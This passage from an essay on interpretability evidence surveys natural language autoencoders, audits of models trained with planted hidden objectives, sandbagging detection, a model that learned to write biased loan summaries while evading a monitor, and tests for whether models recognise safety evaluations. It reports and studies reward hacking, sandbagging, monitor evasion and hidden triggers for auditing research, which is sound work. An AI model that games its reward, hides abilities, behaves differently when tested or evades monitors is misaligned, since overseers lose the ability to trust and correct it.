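A second check, editing the explanation and seeing how the model's behavior changes, could expose such a code. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. If someone changed "agree" to "disagree"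 in the gauge example, the model would start to behave as if the gauges agreed, which would reveal the code.

According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, such edits show that a state affects the output, but not that the text describes the state's role correctly. They imagine an explanation with two parts, that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score.

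This matters because one of Anthropic's main uses of the method is to find out whether a model recognises a safety test without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations contained signs of such recognition 16% of the time, compared with under 1% for real conversations. The figure fell, as expected, when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that it would also fall if the model's internal state only tracked how artificial the prompts sounded.

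### How much of the text is true

Readers can check an explanation's claims about the input against the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and that their rate stayed about the same throughout training. Other researchers report that 64% of claims about themes in the Opus 4.6 explanations were supported, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were related to the subject. For example, the explanation for a passage on Korean historical records included a historical source that was not in the passage.

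The researchers found that deleting a single true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, but only on average. They therefore advise people to look for themes and to give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring words. Nobody has shown that this advice works for claims about the model's reasoning, because there is no text to check them against.

Explanations this unreliable can still help auditors find a planted motive. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been given a motive to exploit known errors in the system that scores its answers. Auditors with the explanations but no training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without the explanations, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model.

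That is an improvement, but the writer was a copy of the altered model, so it could have supplied the motive from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only needs a correct lead, but it means the explanation may not show what the activation contained. Since more than four in five attempts failed, an auditor who finds nothing has learned very little.

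### Tests by other researchers

Another team tested how much the truth of the explanations depends on Claude's first guesses. They trained natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from two sets of guesses. Claude described each snippet as well as it could for the first set and was told to write only falsehoods for the second. After training, the first version scored 0.70 on reconstruction and the second scored 0.68. In the first version, 7.6% of claims about the text were true, compared with 0.7% in the second. The first version's share of true claims had been 21% before training on reconstruction.

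The false guesses may have worked because Claude still quoted the last word of each snippet correctly, and the reconstruction seems to depend heavily on that word. Training did remove useless text. When the researchers ended every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, the writer dropped it within the first eighth of training. The model and training set were small, and Anthropic's explanations of Opus 4.6 were true far more often. Still, the experiment shows that explanations can score highly even when almost every claim in them is false.

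Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed the reader instead. He trained small models on stories made from a template, so he knew exactly what each activation could contain. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The writer's explanation put her at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction scored 0.94. Replacing "market" with another word made the reconstruction worse, so the false word carried information. Similar codes developed in all five ordinary training runs.

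Dingeto then gave the same explanations to a reconstructor that had never seen this writer's work. Where the writer had used a code, its words affected the original reconstructor 53–89% of the time but the new one only 8–23% of the time, while true words still helped both.

Dingeto found a different weakness in a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Paraphrasing the text lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.84 to 0.75, while blanking out the content words lowered it to 0.04, so the reconstructor relied on the text's meaning. But when he replaced specific claims with false ones, only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is there. The score seems to depend on the general subject, so the text could contain invented details and still score well.

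Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much a reader could learn from such text, using a released autoencoder's own reconstructor as a stand-in for the human reader. This should overestimate what a person could do, because a person has not been trained with the writer and has no original activation to compare with. The right explanation scored higher than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the second result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Having an unrelated model reword the explanations made very little difference, so the result was not due to a private code between the writer and the reconstructor.

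### Making people use the explanation

In 2021 Beth Barnes described a scheme, based on work with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, in which the reader is a person from the start. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains it with photographs of dogs. In one labelled set, every husky is standing on snow. People want to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network could learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky", and it would then mislabel the huskies on grass.

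The scheme searches for written instructions *z* that maximise

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)$$

where the sum runs over the labelled photos *x* and their labels *y*. The first term is how plausible people find the instructions. The second is how much probability people give to the correct labels when they follow them. People then use the winning instructions to label the second set, and a model learns to imitate their answers.

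Suppose there are 100 labelled photos and 100 breeds. With the rule about white pixels, people might give the right label a probability of 90% on each photo, for a total log probability (natural log) of about −10.5. They might do equally well with the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. But if they consider the first rule a one-in-a-million idea and the second a one-in-a-thousand idea, including those probabilities brings the totals to −24.4 and −17.4, so the second rule scores higher. If the instructions are in a code that only a machine can read, people have to guess, and the labels alone contribute about −460.

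The scheme therefore scores an explanation by how well it helps people label the photos, so misleading text scores badly unless it happens to help them. A natural language autoencoder, by contrast, can earn a high score with text that misleads every human reader. The final answers also come from people using the instructions, so knowledge missing from the instructions can't affect those answers. Filan wanted the same protection when he suggested deploying a readable reconstruction instead of the network.

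Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm. People could not judge every candidate text, so developers would have to train models to imitate those judgements and keep retraining them as the search reached unfamiliar texts. The instructions would also have to contain everything useful that a powerful network has learned. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than three years to finish a text of 100 million words. A single sentence about 201 and 77 could make the whole text dangerous without making it seem less plausible. Barnes hopes that AI systems could find the relevant parts for people, but people would then have to trust the systems that choose what they read.

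Some knowledge may not fit into words. Barnes therefore considers using a network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". This brings back McDermott's problem, since a snow detector labeled "husky detector" would do as well on the first set of photos as a real husky detector. Barnes hopes people would notice that the supposed husky detector was responding only to snow, not to ears or a tail. To do so, they would have to examine the connections without relying on the label.

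### Rewording and an independent reader

These cases suggest a stricter criterion for written explanations. An explanation should still work after someone rewords it, and it should work for a reader who did not train with its writer. To "work", it has to help the reader predict something that others can check, such as the activation or the model's next answer. The two tests expose different faults:

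| Fault in the explanation | Does rewording expose it? | Does a new reader expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information sits in the layout or the choice of synonyms | yes | yes |
| "Disagree" means "agree" to the reader who trained with the writer | not reliably | yes |
| A false detail makes no difference to the prediction | no | no |

The last row shows why the criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Someone still has to compare the details with the input, or change the network and see whether it behaves as the explanation predicts.

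The new reader should also do better with the explanation than without it, since otherwise its success may come from what it already knew. Someone who has bred huskies for twenty years will label them correctly whatever the instructions are, and a capable language model can work out much of the answer from a vague hint.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a partly independent reader. Its method recovers text from an activation, then evaluates the text with a separate question-answering model that stays fixed during training. It recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the best earlier method. But a model trained for long against one fixed reader can learn that reader's quirks, so the final test needs a reader that played no part in training.

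All of this adds computation and time to a method that already requires a lot of both. The writer produces about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. Training on reconstruction took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for one open model with 27 billion weights. An independent reconstructor must be trained separately, and human readers are even slower.

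The criterion can also reject true explanations. Anthropic's researchers worry that a model with a planted backdoor might hold its trigger in a form that the model can't put into words. If so, rewording the explanation or changing the reader wouldn't help. In other cases the words exist but the reader doesn't know them. An accurate account of the transformer that learned modular addition would be useless to a reader who had never heard of a Fourier transform. A new technical term looks like a private code until somebody defines it, so a fair test has to give the new reader the definitions and time to learn them.

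## What evidence should come before calling a model understood

Feeling that one understands a network is poor evidence of understanding it. People usually get that feeling once they know the technical terms and have followed an explanation to the end. In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments in which students rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step accounts of how a few of the devices work and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick the lock, and gave another rating. The ratings fell once the students had tried to explain the devices.

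Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts, such as capital cities, and disappeared for procedures, such as baking biscuits. People were most overconfident about devices with many visible parts and few hidden ones, perhaps because they mistook seeing the parts for knowing how they work. The students were not specialists, so the effect may be smaller among people who study networks for a living. But researchers looking at a screen full of labelled features also see many parts, which could make them overconfident too. The experiments also suggest a simple remedy, since people became less overconfident once they had to write out the steps.

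### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. An analysis that was standard at the time found parts of the fish's brain that seemed to respond. The scanner divides a brain into thousands of small regions, and the analysis did not correct for testing so many. If 10,000 regions each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem to respond.

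*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes the same check for neural networks. A researcher applies an interpretability method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method still produces a convincing explanation, then a convincing explanation of the trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, along with copies whose weights were randomized. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. Given passages with certain words marked, it then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. The scores for trained and random networks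 were often close, and for the largest model they overlapped.

The scores still measured something, because they dropped almost to the level of guessing when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared. Features in random networks mostly responded to one word or a handful of words at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A description such as "active on the word *river*" can be accurate for both kinds of network, but in a random network it reflects the input text rather than anything training produced. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Other researchers found that autoencoders trained on chess games extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The problem is therefore with a particular score on ordinary text, and may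 not apply to every feature an autoencoder finds.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher randomises the network *B* times and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one})}{B + 1}$$

If three out of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 4%. With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 5% threshold, so the test doesn't need many random networks.

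The experimenters tried it on BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained probes to tell from the activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the same layer in 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers can still hold information about grammar, because much of it comes with the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers. The comparison measures what training added. A third experiment, on a small Pythia model, had a more favourable result. The model's codes for place names contained a good deal of information about where the places are before any layer had processed them. Random layers lost some of this information, and the trained model's final layers held significantly more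 of it than the random ones did.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed every feature's direction at random and never let training change it. In another they let each direction move, but only within a limited distance of its random starting point. On a Google model with about two billion weights, these restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

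| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Picking out known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The looser restriction still leaves room for learning, because a direction at the permitted limit can have 36% of its squared length in a new, learned direction. Ordinary autoencoders may therefore learn something, but the result shows that researchers can't use these four scores to measure how much.

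A simulation by Korznikov and colleagues is more relevant to hidden content. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some common and others very rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most common. This is expected when training on squared error, because missing a rare feature, such as a trigger, adds little to the average error.

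A comparison with random networks can expose an explanation that describes nothing real in the network, but passing that test doesn't show that an explanation is complete. The toy network would easily beat any random network at returning the larger of two numbers, whether or not it had the exception for 201 and 77.

### Several explanations that all fit

An explanation can describe something real even when other explanations fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence could in principle single out one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether explanations of networks are identifiable, using networks small enough for a computer to check every possibility.

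In the tiny network that computes XOR, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own. They then interpreted each neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons, each with a perfect score on interventions. Most of these explanations contradict one another.

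When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The researchers couldn't count every circuit in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These results don't show how many explanations a language model has. A demanding task might reduce the number, but somebody would have to demonstrate that.

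Descriptions of a network at different levels can all be true together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue against looking for the single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole ecosystems, and none of these levels is the true one. But the XOR explanations conflict at the same level. A researcher can't accept both an explanation in which a neuron computes AND and another in which the same neuron computes OR.

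Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use any explanation that gets them all right. Conflicts between explanations become serious when they agree on everything tested so far but disagree elsewhere. After the toy network passes 1,000 tests without an error, the rule "it returns the larger number" fits every result. So does every rule that adds a single exception on an untested pair. There are about 64,500 untested pairs and 255 possible wrong outputs for each, which makes about 16.5 million rival rules, including the true one.

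Better experiments can reduce the number of rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, which works well as an alarm. Two units, A and B, each copy a warning signal, and the alarm sounds if either is on. If a researcher deletes B, then A alone reproduces the alarm's behaviour, and if she deletes A, then B does. "A runs the alarm" and "B runs the alarm" therefore both get perfect scores, and preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because they are equally simple. She can separate them by forcing A to particular values:

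| Experiment | "Only A matters" predicts | "Only B matters" predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal on, force A off | silence | alarm | alarm |
| Signal off, force A on | alarm | silence | alarm |

Only the explanation that includes both units survives. An engineer who believed that only A mattered, and removed it to disable the alarm, would find that the alarm still worked. Under the paper's proposal, researchers would report all the surviving explanations, instead of picking one, when experiments can't decide between them.

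### Predictions written down before the test

It is easy to find an explanation that fits data one has already seen. *Evaluating Explanations*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, therefore separates accuracy, which is how well an explanation fits the data its author had, from fruitfulness, which is how well it fits data the author didn't have. Machine-learning researchers make the same distinction between training data and test data. Psychologists learned its importance after many published findings failed to replicate, and some now register their predictions before running a study.

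Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google showed in 2021 why this matters for features. They examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. In one collection of text, a neuron's top sentences would form a pattern obvious enough to label, but in another collection, the same neuron's top sentences formed a different obvious pattern. Using the first label to predict the top sentences in the second collection would have exposed the mistake immediately.

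A useful prediction must also rule out some outputs. "It returns the larger number" allows only one of 256 possible outputs for each pair, so random guessing would have about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of getting ten pairs right. The vaguer "it compares the two numbers" allows all 256, so its success provides no evidence.

The choice of new inputs matters at least as much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish data researchers might easily have come across before, such as another batch from the same source, from data they seek out to break their own explanation. With the toy network, another batch of random pairs will almost certainly agree with the rule. A researcher who has noticed the units for 201 and 77 can predict an output of 201 for that pair and find out in one run that the rule is false. The people who beat KataGo ran this kind of test.

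### How far random tests can go

Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs at random, and the network gets all of them right. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the toy network, 1,000 tests with no errors give an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.3%, or 197 of the 65,536 pairs. The tester can be fairly confident that the network is wrong on fewer than 300 pairs, but it could still be wrong on 100, or on one.

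The tester would need 3 × 65,536 tests, or about 197,000, to bring the limit down to a single pair. This is three times as many as it takes to run every pair once, because random draws often repeat pairs. If she never repeats a pair, she needs about 62,300 tests for a 95% chance of finding the exception, which is still nearly all the pairs.

Nobody can test a language model on every possible input. A million tests without a failure would put an upper limit of about three in a million on the error rate, which could still mean 3,000 failures a day if people sent the model a billion prompts a day. That limit holds only if the test prompts resemble the prompts people will send. An attacker who knows the trigger will choose prompts that contain it, and a model that recognises tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, may behave differently on all of them.

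None of this arithmetic requires understanding the network. Someone who claims to understand it should therefore be able to draw a conclusion that the tester couldn't have reached by counting, such as which untested inputs the network is most likely to get wrong.

### Audits with planted secrets

Researchers can also measure how well they find hidden content by hiding some themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scores its answers. They gave it documents describing 52 made-up errors, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit many of them. The model also exploited some that it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

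Four teams had three days to investigate the model without being told its objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it failed. This is good evidence that access matters, though the teams with access could search the training documents as well as the network. Natural language explanations of the activations helped later auditors who lacked the training data, but the auditors still failed most of the time.

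Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The teams also knew there was something to find, so the experiment can't measure how often auditors would report a problem in a model that has none.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team trained five models, some innocent and some that sandbagged under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably identify which were sandbagging. Tests of behaviour failed because a sandbagging model could convincingly imitate a weaker one. Further training on a correct demonstration of the task brought back the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the innocent models too, which caused false alarms. This method may satisfy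 a developer who only wants the model's full ability, but it can't satisfy an auditor who wants to know whether the model was hiding anything.

Suppose that, before an audit, there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the auditors find 75% of such objectives and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of a hidden objective falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.25}{0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.90} \approx 2.7\%$$

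But the 75% rate would be measured on objectives that researchers had planted. If auditors find only 20% of the objectives that arise by accident, the chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit is still about 8%, so the audit has changed very little. Nobody knows the detection rate for accidental objectives, because measuring it would require a set of naturally occurring hidden objectives that includes the ones auditors missed.

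There are two reasons to think the rates differ. Planted objectives usually come from a short burst of training on one subject, which may leave clearer traces than gradual learning does. They may also be reflexes rather than the strategic deception that people worry about. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that may simply have learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger may have learned a similar reflex, and a tool that detects this reflex might miss strategic deception.

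Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to write more critical summaries of applicants from the disfavoured countries. It might have done so to fool the monitor, or out of a habit that training happened to reward. Until researchers know which, they can't say whether a detector of strategic deception should flag the model. Smith and colleagues think that deliberately trained models are useful for research but don't remove this difficulty, since researchers still have to work out what such a model believes and wants. An audit that misses planted content is therefore a clear warning about the tools, but an audit that finds it shows only that they work on content of that kind.

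### What the proposed standards would accept

Three recent proposals would require researchers or developers to show quite different things. The toy network with its undiscovered exception is a good test of each.

*Evaluating Explanations* begins with four requirements. An explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace the causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out false. Among explanations that qualify, researchers should prefer those with more of the virtues that philosophers of science associate with truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the most weight on simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve

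$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where *k(E)* is the complexity of explanation *E*. This penalises researchers who rescue a failing explanation by adding special cases. By these standards, sparse autoencoders do only moderately well, partly because some of their features hardly affect the model's output and so can change freely. Research on circuits traces causes well but rarely connects one circuit to another. Compact proofs come out best.

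The formula can favor an explanation that leaves out hidden content. After 1,000 clean tests, "it returns the larger number" fits the data as well as the true rule, which includes an exception. Specifying the exception takes 24 bits, so the true rule is more complex and the formula ranks it lower. Preferring the simpler rule is usually right, since nobody should believe in an exception without evidence. So a researcher can use the virtues to choose between explanations, but not to decide when to stop looking for exceptions.

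Barbiero and colleagues want conditions that a computer could test. They require translations to preserve concepts, and they require a person using the explanation to predict the model's outputs correctly. The explanation must also keep only the information relevant to the task and take a form the person can reason about. For example, someone who can reason only about weighted sums needs a model made of weighted sums. They stress that correct predictions are essential but not enough.

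Checking every prediction is impossible for most models, so one proposal is to compress the input first and check the smaller version. This is equivalent to checking every prediction only if the compression loses nothing that affects the output. In the toy network, the obvious compression keeps the larger number and discards the rest. The output carries about 7.7 bits of information, and the compression loses only about 0.00015 of them, but the lost information contains the exception. A strict test would detect this loss, but a test with any ordinary tolerance would pass the explanation. For a large model, estimating such a small loss could be as hard as finding the exception directly.

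Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that developers and regulators expect too much from understanding a model. They accept that looking inside a model produces useful evidence, but don't think permission to use the model should depend on it. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, because there are exams, supervision, records of outcomes, lawsuits and ways to take away a licence. Understanding also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study in which a model's internal activations revealed hazards more reliably than its answers did, with a gap of 53 percentage points.

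They would authorise a model for one use at a time, on six conditions:

- most real use falls within the approved purpose;
- somebody can check the outputs;
- somebody monitors the model after release;
- a named party is responsible for it;
- the people it affects can appeal;
- there are agreed triggers for withdrawing it.

Each condition gets a 1 or a 0. A single 0 on a required condition blocks approval, so a developer cannot make up for a missing safeguard with a high average score.

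The toy network might well meet this standard for use on the safety valve, and approving it could be right if a second device checked every reading. The six conditions can limit the damage from an exception that nobody knows about, but they concern permission to use a model, and meeting all six doesn't show that anyone understands it. The comparison with surgeons is also limited, because hospitals have long experience of how surgeons fail, and nobody can plant a hidden trigger in a surgeon or make a million copies of her. Withdrawal also comes too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

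### What an honest claim should state

No single source proposes the following list. It is a synthesis of the standards and tests above. Anyone who says that they understand a model should state:

- **Scope.** Which behaviours, inputs and conditions the claim covers, and how the testers chose their inputs.
- **Remainder.** How much the explanation leaves out, by what measure, and what anyone did to find out what the rest does.
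- **Interpretation map.** How complicated the map is, whether the researchers fixed it before the test, and which rival explanations fit as well.
- **Baselines.** How the same method scores on a network with random weights, and how many things the researchers tried before they found the one they report.
- **Concealment.** Whether anyone looked for content that an attacker, or the model, might have hidden, what access they had, and how often the same search finds planted content.

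The rule that Konrad and colleagues apply to deployment also makes sense here. A high score on one item shouldn't make up for missing evidence on another, because a single gap is enough for hidden content to go undetected.

An honest claim about the toy network might read: "The network returns the larger of two 8-bit numbers. It did so on all 1,000 random pairs tested, so its error rate on such pairs is probably below 0.3%. The researchers can explain 37 of its 40 units, using a map they fixed in advance, and the other three barely affect the output on average. Networks with random weights fail the same test. Nobody has looked for a planted exception." This sounds much weaker than "we understand this network", but a safety valve operator who reads it knows that three units remain unexplained and can ask someone to examine them before connecting the gauges.
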